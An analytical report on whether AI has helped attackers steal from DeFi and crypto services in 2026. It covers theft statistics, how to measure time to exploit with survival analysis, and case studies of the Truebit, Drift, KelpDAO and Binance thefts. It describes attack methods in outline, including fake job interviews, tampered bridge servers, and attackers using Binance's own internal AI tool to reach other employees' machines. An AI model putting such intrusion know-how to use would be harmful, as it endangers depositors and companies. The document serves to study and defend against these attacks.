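PeckShield put losses in 2026 up to 31 October at $8.6 billion. Removing the ten largest thefts leaves only about $660 million, or about $790 million a year. Removing the ten largest from 2024 and 2025 combined, using Coinlive's percentages, leaves $1.26 billion, or $630 million a year. That suggests a rise of about a quarter, but the figures come from different firms. Ten thefts are also 5% of the 191 incidents in 2024 and 2025 but less than 3% of those in 2026, and removing the same share of incidents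 from each period would narrow the gap or even close it. Outside the largest thefts, attackers therefore seem to have taken only slightly more money in 2026, spread over many more incidents.

### What the falling median means

The median loss fell by about half, from roughly $811,000 to $400,000. This could have happened because thefts got smaller, or because there were more small thefts and just as many large ones.

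The counts put a limit on how much of the rise could have come from thefts below $400,000. With a median of $400,000 and 377 incidents, about 188 thefts in 2026 took at least that much. Even if every one of the 134 thefts in 2025 had done so, the number would still have risen by 40%. (Leaving out incidents without a loss figure weakens this somewhat. If they were as common all year as in November, the 188 becomes about 155, which is still more than 134.)

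Thefts of at least $1 million probably became more common too. There were at most 67 in 2025, because the median theft was below $1 million. Of DefiLlama's 50 most recent entries on 6 December 2026, 14 were for at least $1 million. If that share was the same from January to November 2026, there were about 106 such thefts in those months, although a sample of 50 is consistent with anything from about 65 to 160.

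The median theft could have fallen because attacks became cheaper. Suppose finding and building an exploit takes $50,000 of skilled labor (an invented figure). Attackers would then lose money by robbing a contract that holds $30,000. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the contract becomes a target. Thefts from such small contracts would raise the number of thefts and lower the median, but would barely change the total stolen. The median could also have fallen because large projects improved their security, which pushed attackers toward small ones, or because small thefts were recorded more completely.

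Token prices also affect the median theft in dollars. Ether rose 68.5% in the third quarter of 2025 to $4,215, according to Coinspeaker, so it began that quarter at about $2,500. On 31 October 2026 it was worth $2,253, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum DeFi TVL Reached $43.997 Billion in Oct. 31 Snapshot* (2026). At that price, the 2026 median of $400,000 is about 178 ether. The 2025 median is 324 ether at the lower 2025 price and 192 at the higher. Measured in ether, the median therefore fell by 45% or 8%, depending on which 2025 price is used. The right method is to convert each theft at the price on its own date and then take the median. Thefts of stablecoins, tokens designed to stay at one dollar, don't need this adjustment.

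Small thefts can also do more harm than their dollar value implies. For the second quarter, DefiLlama found almost no correlation between the amount stolen and the percentage of deposits a project lost over the next 30 days. A project robbed of $250,000 lost about the same share of its deposits as one robbed of $25 million. Of 59 past victims with substantial deposits, the vast majority kept less than 10% of those deposits.

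### Dividing by what attackers could steal

More thefts may just mean there was more to steal. To allow for this, researchers divide the number of thefts, or the losses, by some measure of exposure. They usually use total value locked (TVL) because data companies publish it daily.

In this case TVL fell. Coinspeaker, citing the data company CoinGecko, reports that TVL rose 40.2% in three months to $161 billion at the end of September 2025, which implies about $115 billion at the start of July. DefiLlama's July 2026 newsletter put TVL at $74 billion, and EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Drops 1.8% as Weekly Changes Split Across Major Protocols* (2026) put it at $87.8 billion on 26 October.

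| Exposure measure | 2025 | 2026 | Growth in incidents per unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 11 months | 11 months | 2.8 times |
| TVL in dollars, July | $115 billion | $74 billion | 4.4 times |
| TVL in dollars, autumn | $161 billion | $87.8 billion | 5.2 times |
| TVL converted to ether, autumn | 38.2 million ether | 39.0 million ether | 2.8 times |

Dividing by dollar TVL makes the increase look much bigger, but converting the autumn figures to ether removes nearly all of that effect. EconoTimes rightly notes that this conversion gives a hypothetical equivalent, not the number of coins in contracts, since many deposits are in other tokens. Still, it suggests that falling prices account for most of the drop in TVL. Lower prices make each contract less rewarding to attack but don't reduce the number of contracts open to attack.

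TVL can also change quickly, so averages over the whole period are safer than figures for single days. According to EconoTimes' *DeFi's Aggregate Locked Value Drops Beneath $60 Billion* (2026), TVL was below $60 billion by 8 December, almost a third less than six weeks earlier. Thefts themselves also reduce TVL. The KelpDAO theft set off $13 billion of withdrawals within 48 hours, according to Immunefi. If a researcher measures TVL after such a theft, the theft counts twice, because it both adds an incident and shrinks the exposure.

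Measuring losses, rather than incidents, relative to TVL again runs into the problem of heavy tails, because a single large theft can dominate the ratio. On OP Mainnet, a small blockchain, losses in 2025 were about $1.7 million, or 0.49% of TVL, excluding the Balancer theft. Counting the full Balancer loss there, as Immunefi's rankings do, would raise the ratio to about 37%.

For counting attacks, the number of funded contracts is a better measure of exposure than TVL, because most of the money in DeFi sits in a few services. On 26 October, Lido, Aave and Morpho together held about $51.6 billion, or 59% of all TVL. Lido's holdings fell by about $790 million in a week, which lowered TVL without reducing the number of targets. Attackers looking for neglected code care more about how many contracts hold at least, say, $10,000.

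Anyone with a copy of the ledger could count these contracts each month and divide thefts by the total number of contract-months. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that 10,000 contracts held that much throughout January to November 2025 and 20,000 did in the same months of 2026. Thefts per 10,000 funded contracts would then have risen from 134 to about 189, an increase of 41% instead of 181%. If the number of funded contracts had fallen, the rate would have risen by more than 181%. The thefts counted should come only from the kind of target in the denominator, so a rate per DeFi contract should exclude thefts from exchanges.

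### Is DeFi unsafe, or was it a false alarm?

In May 2026 Manuel Aráoz, co-founder and former chief technology officer of the security firm OpenZeppelin, said he considered "all of DeFi" unsafe. The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* reports that he was advising friends and family to withdraw their money, even from well-established services such as Aave, MakerDAO and Compound. ForkLog's *OpenZeppelin Attributes DeFi Vulnerability to AI Advancements* quotes his argument that coding agents are "superhuman at finding vulnerabilities", and that defenders have to fix every bug while an attacker needs only one. OpenZeppelin disagreed and called the threat real but manageable, according to The Defiant's *OpenZeppelin Pushes Back After Ex-CTO Declares All of DeFi Unsafe*.

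Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the investment firm Dragonfly, said in July that the feared "hackpocalypse" was a "false alarm". In remarks that LCX republished, he argued that 2026 had seen "a lower rate of hacked $ per month", even with April's big thefts, and that the median theft was shrinking. Attackers seemed to be picking small or abandoned projects.

Aráoz spoke after a month in which thieves took about $630 million. That month was poor evidence for his argument because two thefts, from KelpDAO and the exchange Drift, made up about 92% of the total, and neither seems to have required superhuman code reading. Immunefi describes the Drift theft as the result of a six-month North Korean operation to deceive people, and says the weakness at KelpDAO "was not exotic".

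The largest thefts since then don't fit his warning very well either. The top three up to October were at Binance, Bitget (another exchange) and Liquid Network, a system for moving bitcoin. None of the three services he named is among PeckShield's ten victims, although Aave was left with up to $230 million of bad debt after the KelpDAO theft. But this doesn't refute him. If each of the three services had a 10% chance per year of a very large theft, which most depositors would surely call unsafe, the chance that all three would go five months without one would still be about 88%.

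Losses in DeFi as a whole are a better test. Between late August and 6 December, DefiLlama's all-time total of DeFi losses rose from $9.118 billion to $9.364 billion. The increase of $246 million in about 100 days is equivalent to roughly $890 million a year, compared with Immunefi's $680 million for 2025. The annual loss rate rose from around 0.5% of TVL to around 1%. A depositor earning 4% interest would on average have lost a quarter of that interest to theft. DefiLlama's separate total for bridges rose by another $359 million, mostly because of Liquid Network, where the thieves returned $285 million after negotiations. DeFi seems to have become more dangerous for depositors, but an average loss of 1% a year is far from a collapse.

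Qureshi's figure for dollars lost per month was right when he gave it, but the choice of comparison period favored his claim. Losses averaged about $162 million a month in the first half of 2026, against $245 million in January to November 2025. Without the largest theft in each period, both averages are close to $110 million, so the apparent improvement came from including the Bybit theft in the 2025 average. Losses in July 2026 were consistent with his claim, at about $110 million according to The Block's *Crypto lost $110 million to hacks in July* (2026).

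By autumn the comparison had reversed. Immunefi's *Research* page lists September's losses as $742.5 million, the highest of any month in 2026 up to then. Losses from January to November averaged about $800 million a month, or $225 million excluding Binance. The lower figure is still about twice the 2025 average excluding Bybit.

Qureshi's point about typical thefts has held up better. Bitget and Liquid Network account for about $707 million of September's losses, so the other 33 incidents took only about $35 million, or roughly $1 million each. He had good grounds for saying that DeFi was not collapsing. But his figures don't rule out the possibility that AI is helping attackers, starting with small targets, since cheaper attacks would produce the same pattern.

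## Measuring the time from deployment to exploit

If AI reduces the effort needed to read code, the time from deployment to exploit should fall, at least for new contracts. But theft databases list only the contracts that attackers have already robbed. To tell whether attackers have become faster, a researcher also needs data on contracts that they could have robbed but haven't.

### When the clock starts and stops

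The end of the period is easier to date than the start. It should be the time of the block containing the first transaction that leaves an attacker with a profit, not the time of an earlier test transaction or a later public announcement. Subsequent thefts from the same contract by copycats don't count.

The right start depends on the question.

| Clock starts at | What it measures | Main weakness |
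|---|---|---|
| Deployment | How long a contract lasts | The contract may have been empty, or its code may have changed |
| Last upgrade | How long the current code lasts | An old flaw that survives an upgrade looks new |
| Arrival of funds | How long a worthwhile target lasts | Someone has to choose a minimum amount |
| Public disclosure of the flaw | How quickly attackers use a known flaw | Many flaws become public only through the theft |

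The deployment date is a sensible default because the ledger records it for every contract, whether or not the contract was robbed. The other dates are also worth recording because they can differ by years. In the Balancer theft, the flaw was about twice as old as one of the emptied pools. Rekt's *Truebit* (2026), an article on a site where anonymous authors write about crypto thefts, describes the pools as five years old.

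Proxy contracts cause many of these discrepancies. A proxy holds the assets and passes instructions to a second contract, which contains the working code. Developers can upgrade the service by pointing the proxy at new code, which leaves the proxy's address and deployment date unchanged. If a thief exploits a flaw in code added last week to a proxy from 2021, it would be misleading to call this an attack on a five-year-old contract. The ledger also records upgrades, so a researcher can usually work out when the flawed code went live.

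Copied code makes the starting point unclear in a different way. *DeFiScreener* (2026) describes thefts from two projects on BNB Chain (formerly Binance Smart Chain), Utopia and FFIST, about seven hours apart on 20 July 2023. Either one project had copied the other or both had copied a common ancestor. Whoever robbed FFIST may have seen the Utopia theft. Once attackers know about a flaw, they can rob a new copy within hours of its deployment, so the time to exploit can be very short even though nobody has discovered a new flaw. It therefore helps to mark the first theft that uses each flaw and to analyze those thefts separately.

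Some contracts become vulnerable only after deployment. A 2025 change called EIP-7702 let ordinary user accounts on Ethereum and related blockchains carry code, and some older contracts had checks that relied on those accounts having none. OpenZeppelin (2026) reports that an unverified contract with such a check lost $85,000 in August 2025. The contract's age at the time is a poor measure of how long attackers needed to find the flaw.

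*SoK* (2022), a survey of DeFi attacks, measures a similar-sounding interval, the time from the deployment of the attacker's own contract to the first theft. In 56% of attacks there was a gap between the two, and the longest lasted about 25 days. Defenders might be able to spot the attacker's contract during this gap, but the gap doesn't measure how long the victim's flaw went unnoticed.

### Why the average age can't answer the question

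Comparing the average time to exploit from year to year could miss large effects. Faster attacks on new contracts would lower the average, but exploits of newly found flaws in old contracts would raise it, so the two effects could cancel out.

The average time from deployment to exploit can also change when attackers haven't. If a researcher groups thefts by the year of the exploit, the average tends to rise, because the oldest contracts get a year older every year. Grouping by the year of deployment nearly always makes the average fall, because newer contracts have had less time to be exploited. By December 2026, a contract deployed in January 2021 could have lasted almost six years before its exploit, while one deployed in January 2026 could have lasted less than a year. A researcher could easily mistake this fall in the average for an effect of AI.

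### Following every funded contract

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids these problems by following everyone at risk instead of only those who died. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) applied the method to hacked websites.

The first step is to list the contracts at risk in each month. They need to hold enough money to be worth robbing, say $10,000, which rules out most of the 41.2 million live contracts that *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (2025) counted at the end of 2024. *All Your Tokens are Belong to Us* (2024) examined 50 of the most active contracts with one known type of flaw and found that attackers had exploited three. The other 47 were still at risk, and the paper suggests that low balances had put attackers off. Including contracts like these would overstate the time attackers need to exploit a flaw.

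The second step is to follow each contract month by month until an attacker exploits it, it runs out of money or the study ends. If the study ends first, the contract is "censored", meaning that its time to exploit is unknown but is at least its age when the study ended. All its months in the study still count as months at risk. A contract that first receives money two years after deployment joins the study at age two, because nobody could have profitably robbed it before then.

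The third step is to calculate the hazard, the chance that attackers exploit a surviving contract in the next month. For contracts of age *a* in calendar month *m*,

h(a, m) = d(a, m) / n(a, m),

where n is the number of funded contracts of that age that attackers had not yet exploited when the month began, and d is the number that they exploited during the month. The chance of surviving to age *a* without an exploit is then

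S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a)),

using the hazards in the months that the contract lives through.

The table below uses invented figures. It combines contract ages into two groups and months into two periods of equal length so that it stays small. A contract-month is one funded contract at risk for one month.

| Period and age of contract | Contract-months at risk | First exploits | Monthly hazard |
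|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, under a year old | 20,000 | 40 | 0.20% |
| 2025, a year or older | 40,000 | 20 | 0.05% |
| 2026, under a year old | 10,000 | 40 | 0.40% |
| 2026, a year or older | 60,000 | 60 | 0.10% |

The hazard doubled in both age groups, meaning that contracts of every age became twice as likely to be exploited in a given month. A new contract's chance of being exploited in its first year, 1 − S(12), rose from 2.4% to 4.7%. Exploits of new contracts stayed at 40 because there were half as many new contracts to attack, while exploits of old ones tripled. If the new contracts were on average two months old when exploited and the old ones 30 months, the average time to exploit rose from about 11 months to 19. Someone who looked only at that average would wrongly conclude that attackers had slowed down.

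The fourth step is to deal with contracts that leave the study early. An emptied contract should leave because it is no longer at risk, but it can return if someone refills it. A contract that its developers have abandoned should stay for as long as it holds money, so activity is a poor guide to which contracts are at risk. *Mining Characteristics of Vulnerable Smart Contracts Across Lifecycle Stages* (2025) defines a contract's lifespan as the time between its first and last transactions. That is reasonable for studying use, but here it would remove the dormant contracts that still hold money, which are the ones thieves look for when they search old code.

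Emptying is what statisticians call a competing risk, because a contract that has lost its deposits can no longer lose them to a thief. The share of contracts that attackers actually exploit by age *a* is

F(a) = G(0) × h(1) + G(1) × h(2) + … + G(a − 1) × h(a),

where G(j) is the share that is still funded and unexploited after j months. Suppose attackers exploit 0.4% of the remaining contracts each month and depositors empty another 10%. Over a year, attackers would exploit only 2.8% of the contracts, compared with 4.7% if nobody withdrew. For AI uplift the hazard is the better measure, since F falls when depositors leave faster even if attackers are just as quick. The hazard can mislead too, if depositors leave because they have heard about a flaw. The most vulnerable contracts then drop out just before attackers would have reached them. White-hat rescues have a similar effect and deserve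 their own exit code.

The last step is to compare like with like. The usual tool is the Cox model, which *Attributing Hacks* describes:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(w · x).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard at age t, x is a list of the contract's characteristics and w gives the weight of each. The characteristics would include the money held, the blockchain, whether the source code is verified and the calendar month. A weight of 0.69 on a yes-or-no characteristic means having it doubles the hazard. Researchers have already used these methods on DeFi data for other purposes. *Benchmarking Temporal Web3 Intelligence* (2026) draws lessons from one such effort, the FinSurvival 2025 Challenge.

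### Age, date and deployment year

An unusually high hazard for five-year-old contracts in 2026 could have three explanations. Contracts may get riskier as their developers stop maintaining them, attackers may have gotten better tools in 2026, or developers may have written worse code in 2021. All three explanations concern the same contracts, because a contract's deployment date plus its age always equals the current date.

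More data of the same kind doesn't help. Write the hazard as

log h = α × age + β × current date + γ × deployment date.

Adding any number to α and γ and subtracting it from β leaves every predicted hazard unchanged. So a steady upward trend over calendar time, which is what gradual AI uplift would look like, can't be separated from steady trends in age and code quality.

Sudden changes are easier to interpret. If the hazard jumped in the same month for contracts of every age, neither gradual aging nor the quality of one year's code would explain it. Another option is to replace the deployment year with measured characteristics that made that year's code better or worse. One candidate is the version of the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code), because older versions lacked automatic checks for arithmetic errors. This substitution works only if the characteristics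 account for most of the difference between years, which is hard to verify.

### Exploits of old contracts in 2025 and 2026

CertiK has published the best figures on contract age. It counted 73 code-flaw exploits of contracts at least a year old in the first half of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose from 3.75 to 12.2, a ratio of 3.2. The 95% interval for that ratio is about 2.2 to 4.7 if the exploits are independent, and about 1.7 to 6.2 if clustering triples the variance.

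The 2026 count covers only the first half of the year, but it would be 62% higher than the count for the first half of 2025 even if all 45 of the 2025 exploits had happened by June. Many of them probably happened later, since Rekt lists thefts from older contracts at Balancer, Yearn, Abracadabra, Aevo and Rari Capital between October and December 2025. A monthly series would show whether the rise began that autumn and help identify which AI models were available at the time.

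Better coverage is a less convincing explanation here than it was for DefiLlama's counts. CertiK's count of non-phishing incidents rose by only 32% between the two first halves, so exploits of old contracts seem to have grown faster than the rest. But this comparison would be less reliable if CertiK began checking contract ages more carefully in 2026 or dated proxies differently.

The most important missing figure is the number of old contracts at risk. CertiK concludes that attackers are "systematically revisiting legacy codebases", but exploits of old contracts would also increase if more old contracts held money. The midpoints of 2025 and of the first half of 2026 are nine months apart. For growth in the number of funded old contracts to explain the whole 3.2-fold increase, the contracts that turned one year old in those nine months would have to outnumber all the earlier ones by more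 than two to one. That seems very unlikely in a market where most of the money sits in a few established services. Such growth could quite possibly explain a smaller part of the increase, but nobody has published the count needed to check.

CertiK recorded 204 code-flaw exploits in the half-year, of which 73 (36%) hit contracts at least a year old, so most still hit newer contracts.

An old contract may still be in use. Digital Money Box's *The next DeFi drain could come from legacy contracts everyone forgot* points out that theft databases classify incidents by technique and don't record whether the developers had retired the contract. It found at least eight clear cases of theft from retired contracts since March 2025, with losses of about $10.8 million. In one, a thief took $1.34 million from five pools that the exchange Raydium had phased out but never emptied. Under a looser definition,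 there were about ten cases, with losses of $22.5 million. CertiK's two counts add up to 118 exploits of old contracts over roughly the same period. Either most of those contracts were still in use, or reports of thefts rarely mention that a contract had been retired.

### Truebit and unverified contracts

Truebit launched on Ethereum in April 2021 as a way to run large computations off the blockchain and verify the results on it. On 8 January 2026, a thief took 8,535 ether from Truebit, worth about $26 million, in an attack that cost less than $40. Cantina (2026), a security firm, traced the theft to a missing arithmetic check in the formula that priced Truebit's own tokens. The price could come out as zero, so the thief got tokens for free and sold them back for ether.

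The flaw appears to date from launch, which makes the time to exploit about four years and nine months. Truebit's contracts were upgradeable, so its developers could have repaired them at any point. Cantina found no public audits. The developers had never published the source code of the flawed contract, so anyone looking for errors had to work from the compiled program.

Chainalysis treats the theft as part of a pattern. It found that attackers took at least $36.7 million in six months from projects with unverified contracts, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says*. Attackers can run hidden code through a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into something like source code. The output is still hard for people to read, but Chainalysis argues that language models can now analyze it faster than any human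 team, so hiding code no longer deters thieves.

The total comes from four thefts, with Truebit accounting for 71% of the money. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* lists the other three as Trusted Volumes ($5.9 million), Aperture Finance ($3.2 million) and Ekubo ($1.4 million). For scale, CertiK attributes about $152 million of losses in the first half of 2026 to code flaws.

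The mechanism is plausible because checking thousands of obscure decompiled programs is tedious, and cheap AI analysis would change which contracts are worth the effort. The Truebit thief also appears to have been working through a list. According to Rekt, the same wallet had taken about 5 ether from a project called Sparkle twelve days earlier, and the wallet's funding dated back to November.

But systematic searching for flaws is older than capable language models. *The Eye of Horus* (2021) found that attacks on Ethereum contracts tended to cluster on the same day, and suggested that attackers might be scanning the blockchain for similar flaws. It also tracked integer overflows, the type of arithmetic error exploited in the Truebit attack. Researchers had working decompilers for Ethereum contracts by 2018, so a patient person with older tools could have found the Truebit flaw.

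One contract that held $26 million for almost five years, and was exploited only after AI models became good at reading code, can't show that the hazard rate rose. Even with a constant 1% chance of exploitation each month, it would have had a 56% chance of lasting the 57 months from April 2021 to January 2026. Some contracts will last that long by luck and then be exploited. The cluster of thefts from older services around the same time is better evidence of a change. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) mentions speculation that thieves were using AI to re-examine forgotten code, but doesn't confirm it.

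Security firms that see attempted attacks are more confident. In DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, Gabi Urrutia of Halborn calls Truebit a likely candidate for AI help, though nobody has confirmed it. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken, another security firm, describes attackers making identical attempts against many contracts at once and probing thousands in minutes. That is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script can send the same attempt to thousands of addresses. A language model would be more useful for writing a different attack for each contract.

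Chainalysis's explanation can be tested. If AI has removed the protection that hidden code used to give, the hazard for unverified contracts should have risen faster than the hazard for verified contracts of the same age and value. If both rose by the same factor, easier reading of compiled code would not be the main cause. A total for unverified contracts alone can't distinguish these cases, because it has no earlier period or verified group for comparison and no count of contracts at risk. AI probably has made this kind of search easier, but the four thefts are weak evidence of how much that mattered.

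### How quickly attackers reach new contracts

No published dataset appears to show how quickly attackers exploit contracts deployed in 2026. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) is the closest substitute. It covers more than 4,100 DeFi projects launched between January 2020 and January 2025. Attackers hacked about 200 of them, and nearly 80% of the hacks came within 180 days of launch.

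About 160 hacks in the first six months of 4,100 projects is a hazard of 0.65% per project per month. If launches were spread evenly and the data ended in January 2025, the average project was in the study for about two more years after its first six months, so the remaining 40 or so hacks work out at about 0.04% a month. On this rough estimate, new projects were about 15 times as likely to be hacked in a given month as older ones.

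The true gap is probably smaller, because many older projects had presumably lost their deposits by then, and counting them as targets makes the later hazard too low. The clock also starts at the launch of the project, which may include thousands of contracts, so a hack of a week-old contract in a three-year-old project counts as late. Some of the hacks may not be exploits of code flaws, because Landsman and colleagues drew them from DefiLlama's archive, which includes other kinds of breach.

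The difference between the study's figures and CertiK's doesn't establish that attackers have turned to old code. Only about 20% of the hacks in the study came more than six months after launch, while CertiK found that 36% of code-flaw exploits in early 2026 hit contracts at least a year old. A turn to old code would raise the share of old victims, but that share would have risen even if the risk of being hacked had stayed constant, because DeFi as a whole was younger during the study. Projects launched in 2024 also had little time to suffer a late hack before the study ended.

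Xiao, Killian and colleagues also give times to exploit for 48 contracts that attackers exploited after 1 January 2025. The shortest they mention is 0.1 days (less than three hours) from deployment to a $9.6 million theft from Resupply. They found almost no correlation between time to exploit and the value taken. Because the data include only exploited contracts, they can't be used to estimate a hazard.

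A researcher could extend the record fairly easily. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) reports that DeFiHackLabs now holds 871 attacks, 359 of them on Ethereum between July 2017 and June 2026. These records, combined with deployment dates from the ledger, would provide the data on exploited contracts. Counting the funded contracts that survived would take longer because it requires reconstructing balances for every month.

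### The clock for ordinary software

For ordinary software, "time to exploit" usually means the time from public disclosure of a flaw to the first known attack that uses it. Disclosure often comes with a fix, so the figure describes a race between attackers and the people installing the fix. It is negative if attackers used the flaw before disclosure. If a flaw goes unnoticed for ten years after deployment and attackers use it the day after disclosure, its time to exploit is one day measured from disclosure, but about ten years measured from deployment.

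The two measures can therefore respond differently to AI. A model that is good at turning a published fix into an attack would shorten the software measure without finding any new flaws. The nearest equivalent on a blockchain is the delay between an attack on one contract and an attack on a copy of it, such as the seven hours between the Utopia and FFIST attacks.

Recent counts of exploited flaws in ordinary software have the same limits as counts of thefts. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) identified 215 publicly cataloged flaws that attackers were actively exploiting in the first half of 2026, 34% more than a year earlier. The firm, which tracks cyber threats, found that most AI-enabled activity added to attackers' existing methods rather than replacing them.

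## Sorting attacks by type and looking for signs of AI use

If AI helps with only some kinds of theft, a total for all thefts can hide its effect. Researchers can look for that effect by sorting thefts by type to see which types have grown, or by examining individual thefts for direct signs that the attackers used AI. In 2026, a few thefts by North Korean groups complicate both approaches, because they account for most of the stolen money and nobody has shown publicly which AI tools, if any, the thieves used.

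### A working classification

Every database has its own categories, but these six cover nearly all thefts.

| Type | What the thief does | How AI could help | How visible the help would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code flaw | Uses an error in a contract's code or logic | Reading many contracts, writing and testing exploits | Hardly at all in one theft, perhaps in totals |
| Price manipulation | Distorts a price that a contract relies on | Finding contracts with weak price sources, working out which trades would pay | Hardly at all, since the trades look the same whoever planned them |
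| Bridge or infrastructure failure | Gets a supporting system to accept false information | Finding weak settings, breaking into servers | Not on the ledger, perhaps in the victim's server logs |
| Key compromise | Gains the secret keys or signing systems that authorize transfers | Writing malware, finding a way through a company's network | Not on the ledger, perhaps in malware left behind |
| Governance takeover | Gains enough votes or approvals to change a project's rules | Choosing whom to approach, drafting convincing proposals | Votes are public, but the preparation is not |
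| Deception of staff | Tricks employees into giving access | Fake profiles, messages, voices and faces | Best of the six, if the victim kept messages or recordings |

The ledger doesn't record an attacker's tools, so AI help in attacks on code flaws is more likely to show up in totals than in individual thefts. Attacks that rely on deception leave better evidence of AI use, but the victim holds that evidence and may never publish it.

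The types also overlap. If a thief deceives an engineer to reach a signing system, one database may list the theft as phishing and another as a key compromise. It helps to label each theft twice, once for how the attackers got in and once for what failed when the money moved. Most code-flaw exploits need only the second label, since anyone can send instructions to a public contract.

Key compromise also needs a careful definition. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, points out that Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote, and that nobody stole the exchange's keys. A definition limited to stolen keys would therefore exclude the largest theft on record. It makes more sense to include control of a signing system, which gives the thief the same power.

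### How the 2026 thefts divide

From January to November 2026, code flaws accounted for about half of all incidents but only about 5% of the money stolen. Attackers took about $7.3 billion through compromised keys and infrastructure. Four thefts alone add up to that much: Binance ($6.36 billion), Bitget ($387 million), KelpDAO ($292 million) and Drift ($285 million).

Immunefi's total for those months was $8.84 billion, so the 5% attributed to code flaws is about $440 million. Because the percentage is rounded, the true figure could be between about $400 million and $490 million. Code flaws accounted for half of Immunefi's 377 incidents, or about 188, so the average code-flaw exploit took roughly $2.3 million, while the other thefts averaged about $45 million.

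With proportions like these, the total amount stolen is nearly useless for detecting whether AI helps attackers exploit code flaws. If AI accounted for half of all code-flaw losses, that would be $220 million, or 2.5% of everything stolen.

It is hard to say whether $440 million is more than in earlier years, because the available totals cover different things. At the same pace, code-flaw losses for all of 2026 would be about $480 million. Immunefi puts 2025 DeFi losses from all causes at $680 million, so code-flaw losses would be higher in 2026 unless code flaws caused more than about 70% of that total. They may have, since the Balancer theft alone came to $128 million. Code-flaw losses in 2026 would probably be lower than in 2022, when DeFi lost $2.62 billion, unless code flaws caused less than a fifth of that year's losses.

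The number of code-flaw exploits is more informative. The 188 recorded in 2026 exceed the 134 thefts of all types that Immunefi counted in the same months of 2025. Even if all 134 had been code-flaw exploits, the count would have risen by 40%. Some were certainly other types of theft, so the recorded increase must be larger, though better coverage of small thefts could account for much of it.

Within 2026, however, the share of code flaws may have fallen. TRM Labs classed 125 of the 207 incidents in the first half as smart contract exploits, or 60%. If half of the 377 incidents through November were code flaws, only about 63 of the 170 since June were, or 37%. A fall is the opposite of what we would expect if AI mainly helped attackers read code. But the 37% is a rough estimate. If "about half" means 55%, the share since June is 48%, and it would be higher still if TRM Labs counted price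 manipulation and the later figure does not.

### Drift, KelpDAO and Binance

On 1 April 2026, attackers took $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) describes months of preparation, including in-person meetings between Drift's employees and people acting for North Korea. According to The Next Web's *AI gave North Korean hackers a $600 million month* (2026), the attackers posed as a trading firm. They got members of Drift's Security Council, whose approvals could change how the exchange worked, to sign transactions in advance without understanding what they were for. They also invented a token and traded it among themselves until Drift's systems accepted it as valuable collateral. The withdrawals then took about 12 minutes.

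The attackers got in by deceiving staff. The main failure was in governance, though the attack also involved some price manipulation. Nobody has published direct evidence that the attackers used AI. The in-person meetings, which TRM Labs thinks may be unprecedented for North Korean crypto thieves, are among the parts of the operation that a language model is least likely to have taken over.

The attack on KelpDAO on 18 April, which took $292 million, was an infrastructure failure. KelpDAO used a bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains, and a single verifier checked the bridge's messages. TRM Labs found that the attackers had tampered with two servers that supplied the verifier with data. The servers falsely reported that someone had given up tokens on one blockchain, so the bridge released the equivalent on another. The contract worked as designed, and a model that only read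 its code might have found nothing wrong.

AI could have helped the attackers find the weak setup or break into the servers, but again there is no published evidence of this. The thieves also made what looks like a human mistake by leaving about $75 million on Arbitrum, a blockchain whose security council was able to freeze the money and did.

The theft from Binance on 29 October was more than 20 times as large as either of these. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes the company's account, which begins in June, when an engineer on the wallet team clicked a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom.

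In September the attackers approached a second engineer through a recruitment site. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the company they claimed to represent did not exist, and that the interviews included a video call with its supposed chief executive. They then gave the engineer a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to get into the computers of two other employees, including the engineer from June. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs withdrawals, and most of the $6.3 billion left within about 20 minutes. In the two-code scheme, this attack is deception of staff followed by key compromise.

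It is unknown whether the attackers had AI of their own. Despite its headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) notes that nobody has confirmed this, though it cites security experts who think it likely. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) says there is no evidence that AI agents directly carried out the attack, but takes its speed as a sign that the attackers use AI to improve their methods.

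Speed is weak evidence of AI. *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Eric Jardine of Chainalysis, who says the transactions came too fast for a person to have approved them and "had to have been done by a computer." But an ordinary script could send transactions that fast. The same article reports TRM Labs' finding that the preparations visible on public blockchains began only 36 hours before the theft. By then, the attackers had been working on Binance's employees for almost five months.

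The lack of evidence that the attackers used AI is not strong evidence that they didn't. Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said they used a "self-destruct mechanism" that erased their tools and traces. It would probably also have erased any AI-written code or records of prompts they had left on Binance's computers.

### Attackers' AI and victims' AI

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the Binance hack was new because the victim had AI. The rest of the attack involved a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad employee permission, and Segal said that "none of it required a model."

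Databases should record these two kinds of AI involvement separately because they have different causes and remedies. An attacker who uses a model to write malware may gain uplift from it, while one who takes over a victim's AI tool benefits from the access the victim chose to give it. If companies gave AI tools wide access to their networks, thefts of the second kind could increase even if no criminal used a model of their own. Safeguards in public models might stop the first kind of attacker, but the second calls for limits on what a company's own tools can reach.

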